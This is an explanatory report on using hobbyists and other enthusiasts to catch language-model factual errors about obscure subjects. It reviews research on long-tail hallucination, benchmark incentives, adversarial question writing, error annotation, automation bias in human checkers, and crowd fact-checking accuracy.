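# Using knowledgeable amateurs to find AI errors on niche subjects

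## Why AI errors on rare facts go unnoticed, and who could notice them

Language models, which power chatbots and AI search summaries, learn from very large collections of text and will answer questions about almost anything. They now get most well-known facts right. Many of their remaining factual errors concern things that few people have written about, and few readers can catch them. For example, a tester asked Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above its search results, which river lies west of Goldsboro, a town in North Carolina. The system named the Neuse, but the right answer is the Little River. *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder, reports that the system had found the correct tourism page but misread it. The Neuse is the bigger river and does run past the town, so a reader in another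 state would have no reason to doubt the answer, but anyone who fishes or paddles around Goldsboro would see the mistake.

The Goldsboro answer is a long-tail claim, meaning a factual claim about something people rarely write about. Training data therefore contain little on the subject, and few people can check the claim. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. The angler who spots it is an enthusiast, someone who knows a subject deeply but is neither paid for it nor credentialed in it, such as a hobbyist, fan, collector or local historian. Whether enthusiasts could together provide a dependable check on AI systems depends first on where these errors come from and how many remain.

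### Why models get rare facts wrong

Language models are less accurate on more obscure subjects. In *The Chronicles of RIDIC*, Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) had three language models write about 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models. They ranked the subjects by English Wikipedia page views in 2024, split each answer into roughly 25 to 30 statements, and used another model to check each one against Wikipedia. For OpenAI's GPT-5, the strongest of the three, Wikipedia supported 74% of the statements about the most-viewed rivers, such as the Yangtze, and 50% of those about the least-viewed, such as the River Yare. For cars, the share fell from 77% for the most-viewed to 63% for the least-viewed, which include the Renault Avantime and the Moskvitch 402. Llama 3, a much smaller model, dropped from 58% to 25% on rivers.

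Part of that drop comes from the method. Obscure subjects have thin Wikipedia pages, and a true statement that the page omits counts against the model. When the researchers added other Wikipedia pages as evidence, GPT-5's gap on rivers shrank from 24 percentage points to 13. GPT-5 was also less accurate about the lengths of obscure rivers. Its typical error (the root mean square) was 51 km for the most-viewed rivers and 99 km for the least-viewed, even though the obscure rivers are mostly shorter. GPT-5 dates from 2025 and newer models know more, so the overall decline is safer to rely on than the exact percentages.

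There is a statistical reason to expect such a slope, even if the training text contains no mistakes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes facts that follow a pattern from facts that do not. A model can learn the patterns in spelling, but birthdays have no pattern, so if the training text never gives a person's birthday, the model has no way to tell the true date from the other 364. One can estimate how many such facts are missing by counting the facts that appear exactly once, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If many facts appear only once, many others probably do not appear at all.

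From this Kalai and colleagues derive a floor under the errors of a base model, meaning a model that has learned to imitate text and has had no further training. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose fact appears nowhere else in the data, and W is the number of wrong answers for each question. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is roughly how far the model's probabilities depart from the real frequencies. Ordinary training tends to keep it small. Suppose 20% of birthday facts appear only once, and W is 364. With a billion training examples, the two middle terms are about half a percentage point each, so a well-calibrated base model would be wrong on at least about 19% of birthdays.

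The floor does not bind a finished product, because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, a model could avoid hallucinating by answering only what it knows and otherwise saying "I don't know". They attribute the persistence of hallucination to the benchmarks developers use to compare their models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. At a threshold of 90% the deduction is nine points, so a model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 points from answering and does better to abstain.

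*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a research survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), describes further causes in the training process. Each passage of training text adjusts the model's parameters a little. A rare fact produces few adjustments, and later ones from common material can overwrite them. A model can also lower its training error by predicting a generic, likely continuation where the true one is an unusual name. According to the survey, however, training on human ratings can have the opposite effect, teaching a model to hedge or decline when a question is obscure. Models differ a good deal in whether they tend to guess or decline.

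### How often current models are wrong

The clearest measurements of that difference come from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced its test of hard factual questions, which models answer from memory, without web search. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and declining to answer scores zero. The resulting index, now called the net score, runs from −100 to 100. A separate figure, the hallucination rate, measures how often a model gave a wrong answer, instead of a partial answer or none, on the questions it failed to get right.

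Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that when the test came out in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero, and all but three of the models tested were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. In October 2026 the company replaced the test with a harder set of 3,000 questions. The old and new scores are not directly comparable, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, but models have clearly improved. Soon after the change, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score at 54, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46. The highest accuracy was 68%, for Fable 5.1, and the lowest hallucination rate was 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

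The net score alone can mislead. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score and 11% hallucination rate imply that it got about 59 questions in a hundred right and 5 wrong, while Fable 5.1 got 68 right and 22 wrong. Fable 5.1's users therefore receive more correct answers but also more than four times as many false ones. On the older question set, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, but also had a higher hallucination rate (72.6% against 63.6%), so the two effects cancelled out.

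The questions behind these numbers are deliberately hard, so everyday use should produce fewer errors. But Jackson and colleagues drew the questions from 42 "economically relevant" topics in fields such as law, health, business and software, which leaves out most hobby subjects. The numbers may understate errors on those subjects, because a model that has learned when not to answer questions about tax law may not have learned the same for narrow-gauge railways.

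The AI Overviews test is useful for judging models that can look things up in search results. The New York Times commissioned it from Oumi, an AI company, which ran 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI wrote. According to The Decoder, AI Overviews answered 85% correctly in October 2025, when Google's Gemini 2 model powered them, and 91% in February 2026, after the move to Gemini 3. Google replied that the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains errors and does not reflect what people really search for. This is a reasonable objection to the overall rate, since OpenAI kept only questions that at least one model had failed, and Oumi graded the answers with an AI model that can itself be wrong. The objection matters less for claims about obscure facts, because questions that a model has already failed are probably more obscure than a typical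 search.

Oumi also checked whether the pages Google linked to supported its answers. Among correct answers, the share without full support rose from 37% to 56% between the two rounds. A reader who clicks through therefore often cannot confirm the answer, and sometimes the sources conflict. For the Bob Marley Museum in Jamaica, the AI Overview drew on a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page with conflicting information, and gave the opening year as 1987 instead of 1986. More generally, Braslavski and colleagues point out that users find factual errors harder to detect than answers that contradict their own question, because the text is plausible, consistent and confident.

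### Who could check

Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems that produce too much output, or output that is too hard, for the supervisors to check directly. A long mathematical proof is an example of hard output. Long-tail claims are mostly a problem of volume, because each one is easy for the right person to check, but every subject needs a different person. An Avantime owner, for example, may need only a few seconds to reject a wrong engine size.

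Paying experts to check every niche subject would be too expensive. Wikidata, the open database linked to Wikipedia, lists 426,449 rivers, and fewer than one in ten has an English Wikipedia page. If an expert spent ten minutes checking one AI answer about each river, the work would take about 71,000 hours, or about 35 years of full-time work. That would cover only rivers, in one language, for one version of one model. Developers sensibly spend their money on experts where mistakes do the most harm. Physicians wrote the grading rules for HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations, but a comparable budget is unlikely for a subject like the River Yare.

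Automatic checking is cheaper, but it needs a reference, and references on obscure subjects are often thin or wrong. Braslavski and colleagues had to leave out subjects with very short Wikipedia pages for lack of evidence. They also found a Wikidata entry that gave the length of the Chicago River as 1.6 miles, while Wikipedia gave it as 156. Someone who knows the river would have spotted the mistake in Wikidata, but a program relying on that entry would have marked a correct answer as an error.

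The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic argument for relying on such people in his 1945 essay against central economic planning, "The Use of Knowledge in Society". A planning board can assemble scientific experts, he wrote, but much of the knowledge an economy runs on concerns particular circumstances of time and place, such as which machine stands idle or which ship has room in its hold. That knowledge is scattered among the people on the spot, and no board can collect it all. An AI company is in much the same position when it assembles a panel of experts. It can hire a historian of the motor industry but not everyone who has taken apart a Moskvitch 402.

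The analogy has limits, though, and they bear on whether the idea can work. Hayek had a mechanism for putting the fragments together: prices. When tin becomes scarce its price rises, and people everywhere use less of it without needing to know why. A fact about a river has no price. The shipper with an empty hold also profits from acting on what he knows, whereas an enthusiast who corrects a chatbot usually gains nothing. One difference does favour enthusiasts. Hayek was largely concerned with knowledge that goes stale within days, while the engine size of a 1950s car stays the same, so a correction made once can serve for good. Enthusiasts can of course be wrong, and a club can repeat the same piece of lore for decades. Any scheme that relies on them needs some way of sorting their good corrections from their bad ones. (A correction, here, is a report that a specific claim is wrong, with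 the right answer or a source where the reporter has one.)

Community Notes, on the social network X, is a working system that does this among strangers. A volunteer who thinks a post is misleading writes a short note under it, normally with a link to a source. Other volunteers rate whether the note is helpful, and X shows it to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other approve of it. A scoring rule of this sort is called a bridging algorithm. New volunteers start by rating other people's notes and earn the right to write their own. X's staff do not choose which notes appear. Meta and other companies have copied the design, and much of the evidence on how well volunteers can correct errors comes from Community Notes. That evidence only partly applies to AI answers. Many disputed posts on X attract raters from opposing sides because they are political and public, but an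 error about an engine size is not political, and a private chatbot answer usually has only one reader.

### From error to fix

An error in a model gets corrected only if five steps all succeed. Someone who knows the subject has to see the answer, notice the mistake, and take the trouble to report it. Someone then has to adjudicate the proposed correction, which means deciding whether it is itself right, and the developer has to use it. The table follows 1,000 errors through these steps using invented probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps succeeded.

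| Step | Probability | Errors still on course for a fix |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who knows the subject sees the answer | 0.5 | 500 |
| That person notices the error | 0.6 | 300 |
| That person reports it | 0.1 | 30 |
| Adjudicators accept the report | 0.8 | 24 |
| The developer uses the correction | 0.5 | 12 |

The overall rate is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.012, so the developer fixes 12 of every 1,000 errors. Only the 10% reporting rate looks very low, and it limits the total the most. Perfect adjudication would raise the total from 12 to 15, while doubling the reporting rate to 20% would raise it to 24. Even if the other four steps worked every time, a 10% reporting rate would hold the total to 100.

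The table counts only real errors. People also report correct statements, and each mistaken report that adjudicators accept can add a new error to the model. Suppose adjudicators receive 30 mistaken reports alongside the 30 sound ones, and accept 80% of the sound reports and 20% of the mistaken ones. The developer then gets 24 good corrections and 6 bad ones, so one in five is wrong. An easier reporting button might well double the number of sound reports. If it also quadrupled the number of mistaken ones, one in three corrections would be wrong unless adjudication improved.

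## How amateurs find errors in AI answers

Amateurs who know a subject can find errors in AI answers in three ways. They may notice an error while using a system for something else, write questions they expect a model to get wrong, or mark what is false in an answer a researcher gives them. These methods turn up different errors and different false alarms.

### Running into errors by chance

The academic term for chance discovery is everyday algorithm auditing. Shen, DeVos and colleagues introduced it in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (2021) for cases where ordinary users detect and investigate harmful behaviour in a system they already use. They collected 15 cases and studied four closely. Typically, a user notices something odd and tells others, the group proposes and tests explanations, and sometimes the company makes a change.

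The best-known case began in September 2020, when a Twitter user posted a wide image of a video call with a Black colleague. Twitter's automatic cropping showed only the user, who had lighter skin. The user swapped their positions in the image and got the same result. Other users then divided up the testing without anyone in charge. One put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long picture, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. Someone suggested that his red tie was the reason, but the preview still showed him after a user swapped the ties. Others varied the background and the contrast, or tried cartoon characters and dogs. Twitter had tested the software for bias before releasing it, but after the users' tests, the company said it would rely less on the cropping model.

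Public attention is a poor guide to whether users are right. Booking.com guests who gave a hotel the lowest mark in every category found that the site still calculated a score of 2.5 out of 10. They were correct, and Booking.com later lowered the minimum to 1, but the site gave them no way to talk to each other and the case got little publicity. Yelp had forums where small business owners could talk to each other, and from 2011 they accused the site of hiding good reviews of businesses that refused to buy advertising. The accusation led to lawsuits and wide coverage, but it was never proved and the lawsuits failed.

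Most of the 15 cases concern unfair treatment rather than factual errors. The closest to a long-tail claim is a Google Translate error that turned the Persian for "condolences" into "congratulations" when the message was addressed to people of certain countries, such as Lebanon. Someone who could not read Persian could not have noticed the error. People are less likely to find errors about most rare facts by chance, because they tend to ask chatbots about things they do not know. The owner of a Renault Avantime, for example, has little reason to ask for the car's engine size. Anyone could also repeat the Twitter tests and see the result, whereas a chatbot may answer differently the next time.

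### Machine text on hobbyists' own pages

Errors in machine-written text are more likely to be found when the text appears in front of people who already look after the subject. This happened at Fandom, which hosts wikis written by fans of games, films and books. According to Fandom's *Help:Quick Answers*, the company began experimenting in 2023 with a generative model that took questions from Google's results pages and answered them using what fans had written on the wikis. Earlier features that needed a lot of manual writing had generally failed, and Fandom wanted one that could scale.

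Fandom began testing its AI-powered Quick Answers feature in August 2023 but paused it after a backlash over errors in the answers, according to AlternativeTo's *Fandom's new AI-powered Quick Answers feature faces backlash due to inaccuracies*. *Fan wiki hosting site Fandom rolls out controversial AI features* reports that users could opt out when the feature returned. Fandom also let wiki administrators and editors review the answers and add their own.

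These were good conditions for catching mistakes because the editors had written the source pages, and a typical question, such as who trained Geralt of Rivia in *The Witcher*, has a definite answer (Vesemir). The protest shows that editors noticed some errors, but we can't tell from it what share they caught.

A few Wikipedia editors noticed unnatural writing that looked machine-made and formed WikiProject AI Cleanup to deal with unsourced and badly written AI text, according to 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes*. An editor can recognise the style without knowing the subject, so a small group can screen a huge number of articles. But a well-written sentence can contain a false date, and clumsy writing can be accurate, so an editor still has to check the source to confirm a factual error.

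Translations are easier to check because readers can compare them with the original. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* describes how editors examined a project that used AI to translate articles. The project uses a second model to look for errors, a step its representative, Zimmerman, called "a complement to manual review, not a substitute for it".

### Writing questions that models fail

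Quiz bowl, an academic competition, has a ready-made community of people who can deliberately probe AI models for errors. In a match, a moderator reads out a paragraph of clues, from hard to easy, and players interrupt as soon as they know the answer. Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018), in *Trick Me If You Can*, gave question writers a tool that showed a model's top five answers as they typed and highlighted the words behind its prediction. One writer began a question about Brahms with a clue naming Karl Ferdinand Pohl. The model answered correctly at once, since Pohl's name appears on Brahms's Wikipedia page. When the writer replaced the name with Pohl's job, archivist of the Vienna Musikverein, the model incorrectly answered Chopin.

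The 115 writers produced 1,213 questions. To check that these were not simply bad questions, the researchers mixed 60 of them with 60 ordinary championship questions and read them to experienced players. The players got 89.7% of the new questions right and 84.2% of the ordinary ones, a difference that could be chance, and they answered the new ones earlier. One model's accuracy fell from 54.1% on ordinary questions to 32.4% on the new ones. In a live match, a system that had beaten an expert team 475–200 on ordinary questions lost 300–30 on the new ones to a team of similar strength.

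But most of these questions did not test rare knowledge. Their answers were nearly as common in the training data as the answers to ordinary questions, with 14.9 examples each compared with 16.9. In a sample of 100 questions, 25% required several steps of reasoning and 38% reworded familiar clues (a question could count in more than one category). Rewording "suicide" as "self-inflicted method of death" does not test long-tail knowledge, and a better model will soon handle it. Only 26% of the questions used clues that the models had not seen. One of those, about Lillian Hellman's play *The Little Foxes*, relied on a long-tail claim, a critic's remark that Hellman got the price of a dozen eggs right.

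Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, measured how quickly such questions lose their difficulty. From the answers of people and models, they estimated how skilled each respondent was and how hard each question was, and then scored each question:

AdvScore = μ/(1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

Here μ is the probability that a skilled human answers correctly minus the probability that a skilled model does. δ measures disagreement among the best human players, which often means that a question is ambiguous, and κ measures how well the question separates strong respondents from weak ones. A positive score means that people have the advantage. Of the four question sets, the 2018 quiz-bowl questions scored highest in 2020, but their score had dropped sharply to 0.13 by 2024. Two of the other sets had been below zero since 2022. Sung and colleagues' own set, AdvQA, scored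 0.31 and declined least, although the newest models they tested date from 2024.

Models have since overtaken good players even on questions aimed at AI weaknesses. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes tournaments that paired 23 experienced players with AI systems built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well behind the best. On the team questions, the humans alone were right 42.8% of the time and a randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59.4% of the time. The question writers had meant these questions to be hard for people too, so the comparison with 2018 is loose, but models have clearly improved relative to players.

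Probing also produces false alarms, because a model can "fail" a question whose official answer is wrong or incomplete. In early trials for AdvQA, paid crowdworkers often wrote ambiguous questions, such as "Who led the final siege of Constantinople?", whose answer depends on which siege counts as final. Sung and colleagues switched to experienced trivia writers, had editors review the questions and dropped those that players objected to, which left 182 of the 399 submitted questions.

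Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from specialists, shows what can happen with weaker checks. Question writers had to show that leading models got each question wrong, but reviewers needed to spend only five minutes on it and did not have to verify the answer. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, a critique of the exam, reports that about 30% of the answers in those fields are probably wrong. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the exam's answer was oganesson. The critique objects that only five atoms of oganesson have ever existed and that chemists expect it to be a solid.

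A few wrong answers can become a large share of a test that keeps only the questions models fail. Suppose specialists draft 1,000 questions and get 50 of the answers wrong. If models answer 90% of the other 950 correctly, they fail 95 of them, and they also disagree with the 50 wrong answers. The test then has 145 questions, and about a third of them have wrong answers. If better models get 98% of the 950 right, only 19 of those questions remain alongside the 50 bad ones. As models improve, an apparent error is therefore more likely to be the question writer's mistake.

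*Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) points out that when a model fails an obscure question, a non-expert cannot easily tell whether the cause is bad reasoning, a misunderstanding or missing knowledge. It therefore recommends questions that are easy for people and hard for models. This is sensible for studying how models reason, but it would exclude many of the facts that enthusiasts are best placed to check. A second person who knows the subject has to confirm a model's failures on those facts.

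### Marking errors in finished answers

In structured annotation, the checker receives a complete answer and looks for mistakes. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents five datasets for testing how well people or models do this. Each contains long solutions that experts confirmed as correct or marked with the location or nature of the error. The experts also recorded which items were unambiguous enough to use.

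| Dataset | Material | Items experts marked reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | Model-written answers to medical questions | 222 of 319 |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Science solutions, with flawed versions by experts | 382 of 396 |
| Modified TheoremQA | Model-written mathematical solutions | 190 of 190 |
| Python650 | Arguments for and against computer programs | 1,266 of 1,296 |
| CELS, law | Answers with a verdict on every sentence | 40 of 40 |
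| CELS, surgery | The same | 212 of 220 |
| CELS, Lojban | The same | 120 of 192 |

Lojban is a constructed language with a grammar based on formal logic, and the people who know it are mostly hobbyists. Of the subjects in the collection, it is the closest to an enthusiast's subject, and it lost the largest share of its items. A clean test may be harder to prepare when few people can check the work.

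The checker first says whether a solution is correct and then identifies the error. A checker can get the first task right and the second wrong. One part of Python650 consists entirely of arguments that give the right verdict on a program but the wrong description of its error. Corrections can also be wrong, as when a hobbyist rightly rejects an engine size but replaces it with another wrong one.

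Recchia and colleagues tested models from GPT-4o to o3 and Claude Opus 4. The results varied widely between datasets, and on some tasks the expert baseline was higher than the best model's score. In medicine, the baseline was a human clinician's performance. For the mathematics and science sets, it was how often o3, given the correct and flawed solutions with labels, agreed with the solutions' authors about where the first error was. That agreement rate is a check on the answer key and is little guide to how often an unaided person would find the mistake, so the results are weaker evidence for human checkers than they seem.

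People and models both miss errors in long texts. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark for finding errors in research papers, cites controlled studies in which expert reviewers missed major errors and still recommended publication. GPT-5, the best of the five models tested, identified the error in 39.1% of cases when allowed to name ten candidate passages. Newer models probably do better.

### How a model's answer sways the checker

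Someone who marks an answer has to read it, and reading it may change what they believe. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) studied this in people without expertise. The researchers hired 106 freelancers, who each judged 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. For each question, participants estimated how likely each choice was to be correct, read GPT-4's answer and revised their estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI help, and gave a final estimate. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right (it was right on 36 of the 48). Half of them also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to help check its answer.

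Participants with the list ended up 73% accurate and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 75%, so after about 16 hours of research each, participants were no more accurate than if they had simply believed the model. The research even made them more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. They could somewhat distinguish right answers from wrong ones, since the odds they gave to GPT-4's answer grew about twice as much when it was right. But someone who weighed the evidence evenly should usually become less confident in a wrong answer, unless the available evidence on those 12 questions happened to be misleading.

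Participants' explanations suggest that many went wrong by treating a lack of contradiction as support. One reported finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be correct. This is an especially bad rule for claims about niche subjects, because the web often has no information that either supports or contradicts them.

All 106 people saw GPT-4's answers, so the main experiment cannot show how well they would have done without them. The longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), adds ten people who researched the same questions without any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points against 4 to 6 in the other groups. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, while two others scored only 50% and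 58%. The comparison is inconclusive because the group was small and not randomly assigned, but the pattern is what one would expect if seeing the model's answer moves everyone's accuracy towards the model's, raising the scores of weak checkers and lowering those of strong ones.

Recchia and colleagues also ran an earlier experiment in which 192 people could question GPT-3.5 before answering. Each person got four questions, and GPT-3.5's initial answer was wrong on one of them. After the conversation, the average probability that people gave to the model's answer had risen from 53% to 81%. They still reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model had started out wrong, though in 20 of those the model had itself switched to the right answer during the conversation. (Anyone reporting an error should therefore save the exact answer, because the developer may not see the same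 one.)

Half of the participants first read arguments a model had written for each of the two choices. Their odds on the model's answer then rose about threefold, compared with fivefold for the others. They were also more accurate when the model was wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly better.

People who already know the answer are much harder to mislead. In Gor and colleagues' tournaments, teams gave their own answer before they saw those of two AI teammates, and they kept a correct answer 98% of the time. When they had no answer or were unsure, which was about half of all cases, they adopted an AI answer 96% of the time, even though the AI was right in only 73% of those cases. So they caught errors mainly because they already knew the answer, and seldom by spotting flaws in an explanation. When a team was wrong and one AI agreed with it, however, the team rejected a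 correct answer from the other AI 64.5% of the time.

### Which method suits rare facts

Structured annotation suits long-tail claims best when the annotators already know the subject. It sends them answers to questions they would have had little reason to ask. In the invented example, the developer fixed only 12 of 1,000 errors. If enthusiasts agreed to mark answers sent to them, the steps of seeing the answer and reporting the error would nearly always succeed. Multiplying the other probabilities gives 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24, so the developer would fix about 240 of every 1,000 errors in the answers sent out.

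Annotation also records which statements the checker accepted, so a second enthusiast can review a sample of them to estimate how many errors the first checker missed. A complaint about one bad answer or a set of questions chosen because models fail them can't provide this estimate.

The experiments suggest choosing checkers for their knowledge first and their diligence second. Recchia and colleagues paid their freelancers $17.50 a question and got no improvement on GPT-4. The experiments also suggest asking checkers to write down their own answer before they see the model's. None of these studies tried this with hobbyists checking AI answers about their own hobby, so the benefit is inferred from results with quiz players and hired freelancers.

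The other two methods can help decide which answers to send out. Enthusiasts know where sources tend to go wrong, for instance when two cars share a name, and can suggest plain questions about those points. Chance reports can reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to look for. Shen and colleagues describe a team that spent months removing gender and racial bias from an image-captioning system. The team learned only after release that the system was labelling mosques and synagogues as "churches".

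## How accurately non-professionals judge factual claims

Sending AI answers to volunteers is worthwhile only if their verdicts are usually right. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which people with no special knowledge of the subject judged news articles. The closest tests of enthusiasts come from biology, where many hobbyists identify animals and plants from photographs.

### Crowds and professional fact-checkers

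*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) found that small groups of laypeople could come close to professional fact-checkers. The researchers used 207 articles from Facebook, whose algorithms had flagged them as possibly misleading. They recruited 1,128 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each person rated the accuracy of 20 articles from only the headline and opening lines, though half also saw the publisher's web address. They took about 36 seconds per article. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article online.

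The professionals' ratings correlated with each other at 0.62 on average, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. The researchers then compared the average rating of politically balanced groups of laypeople with the three professionals' average. The correlation was 0.58 for groups of eight who saw the publisher, which is statistically indistinguishable from 0.62, and 0.66 for groups of 22. But individual participants often misjudged headlines.

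Disagreement among professional fact-checkers limits how well any crowd can score against them. Suppose each fact-checker's rating is a shared view plus an independent error, and the errors are similar in size. If two fact-checkers' ratings correlate at r, then each one's ratings correlate with the shared view at √r, and the average of three correlates with it at √(3r/(1 + 2r)). With r = 0.62, a crowd that matched the shared view perfectly would correlate at only 0.79 with one fact-checker, but at 0.91 with the average of three.

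This also means Allen and colleagues' main comparison favoured the crowd. They scored laypeople against the average of three fact-checkers, but each fact-checker against only one other. On the same assumptions, the crowd's 0.66 corresponds to about 0.57 against a single fact-checker, which is below the professionals' 0.62. *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues, 2021) points out the mismatch and notes that the like-for-like figures in Allen and colleagues' appendix put the crowd slightly below one fact-checker.

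All three fact-checkers chose the same category (true, misleading, false or can't tell) for only 49% of the articles. Allen and colleagues estimate that a crowd of 26 would correctly classify an article as true or not true 83% of the time when the fact-checkers all agreed, and 74% of the time when they didn't.

### Why another experiment found crowds worse

In *Moderating with the Mob* (2021), Godel, Sanderson and colleagues tested how accurately crowds judge fresh news. Each day they took the most popular article from each of three groups of low-quality news sites (left-leaning, right-leaning and neither), 135 articles in total. Roughly 90 Americans and a panel of professional fact-checkers judged each article within 72 hours of its publication. The researchers treated the fact-checkers' most common verdict as the right answer.

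Crowds of non-professionals matched the professionals' most common verdict less than 63% of the time, while a single professional matched the most common verdict of the others 72.8% of the time. Limiting the crowd to people who knew a lot about politics raised its score only to 64%. The best machine-learning models that used the crowd's answers reached 68%, close to the 69.4% that professionals scored on the same test articles.

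Two of the researchers, Sanderson and Tucker (2021), discuss the conflict with Allen and colleagues in *A Modest Ox*, an article for Tech Policy Press. They name three main differences between the studies. Allen and colleagues included some articles from mainstream outlets, which laypeople seem to judge more accurately. Many of their articles were months or years old, so the facts were well established. Their participants saw only headlines and opening lines, whereas Godel and colleagues' participants read full articles.

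Resnick and colleagues tested some of these explanations by giving new raters 368 articles drawn from both studies. They collected 54 ratings per article in each of three conditions, split equally among liberals, moderates and conservatives. One set of raters only read the article. A second set also had to search for evidence and submit the best link they found, and a third set reviewed links that the searchers had found. Four journalists rated the same articles, and the researchers scored each group of laypeople or journalists by how well it predicted the rating of a journalist outside the group. The table shows how many laypeople, rounded up, were needed to match one, two or three journalists.

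| What the laypeople did | To match one journalist | To match two | To match three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the article | 8 | More than 54 | More than 54 |
| Read it and searched for evidence | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Read it and reviewed other people's links | 4 | 14 | More than 54 |

Reading the full article evidently does not make crowds less accurate. The choice of articles does not seem to explain the conflict either, because the results were similar for both sets. But Resnick and colleagues' raters saw the articles weeks or months after publication, so Godel and colleagues' scores could still be lower because their raters judged newer articles. Chance could also explain the difference, since it can move a score by about eight percentage points in either direction with only 135 articles.

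People who searched for themselves agreed with each other less than people who reviewed the same links, but their average judgment was more accurate. Resnick and colleagues suggest that reviewing the same links led people to make the same mistakes, which averaging cannot remove. However, the advantage of searching may be partly due to who stayed in the study. Of the 2,185 people assigned to search, 28% passed the entry test, compared with 41% of those who only had to read, so the searchers who remained may have been more diligent to begin with.

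The benefit of searching seems to conflict with Recchia and colleagues' finding that freelancers who researched questions online did no better than GPT-4. This is probably partly because the freelancers had already seen a persuasive answer from the model and had to learn about a specialised subject. A popular news story usually has other coverage that a layperson can understand.

### Volunteers who write corrections

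Accuracy is easier to achieve on Community Notes than in these experiments, because volunteers choose what to correct instead of judging articles that researchers chose. According to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*, a team led by John Ayers assessed a random sample of 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines from the system's first full year, which began in December 2022. The reviewers, who included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, judged 97.5% of the notes entirely accurate, 2% partly accurate and 0.5% (one note) inaccurate. About half of the notes cited highly credible sources such as peer-reviewed studies, and 7% relied on weak ones such as blogs.

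The sampled notes had already passed X's rating process, so the 97.5% measures precision, the share of published corrections that are right. It does not measure how many false posts the volunteers missed. X publishes only about 11% of notes, according to *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026). The subject matter also made accuracy easier. One of the researchers said that the notes "typically addressed obvious misinformation", according to UC San Diego's *Study Finds X’s (Formerly Twitter’s) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers*.

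On Cofacts, a Taiwanese site, volunteers reply to suspicious messages that people submit. *Unraveling the Potential of Crowds* (Zhao and Naaman, 2023) compared volunteers' and professional fact-checkers' verdicts on 321 messages that the volunteers had received before the professionals covered the same claims. The verdicts agreed 98.8% of the time. But the professionals rated 309 of the messages false, so a volunteer who answered "false" every time would have agreed with them 96% of the time.

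The volunteers called only 16 messages true, and the professionals rated four of those false. Most of the four were closer to misunderstandings than mistakes. In one, a volunteer confirmed that a new medical technology was on the market, while the professionals contacted a hospital and learned that it did not have the technology. Sixteen messages are too few to show how well the volunteers recognise true claims, which matters for checking AI answers because most statements in them are true. The results also describe a few practised people more than a crowd, since nine accounts wrote about 80% of all replies on the site.

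### When the subject is specialised

A crowd's accuracy depends heavily on the claims it judges. Allen and colleagues point out that almost anyone can tell whether the earth is round or a cube, but few people know whether the Pacific is at most 34,000 or 36,000 feet deep. Claims about niche subjects are usually like the Pacific example, because both the true and false versions sound plausible.

In *Investigating Differences in Crowdsourced News Credibility Assessment*, Bhuiyan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked 49 journalism students and 26 freelancers to rate the credibility of 50 popular articles about climate and the environment, and compared their ratings with those of three journalists and three scientists. The average rating from 15 laypeople correlated with the journalists' average at about 0.87 but with the scientists' at only 0.72. Averaging the ratings of 25 laypeople brought the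 result no closer to the scientists' average.

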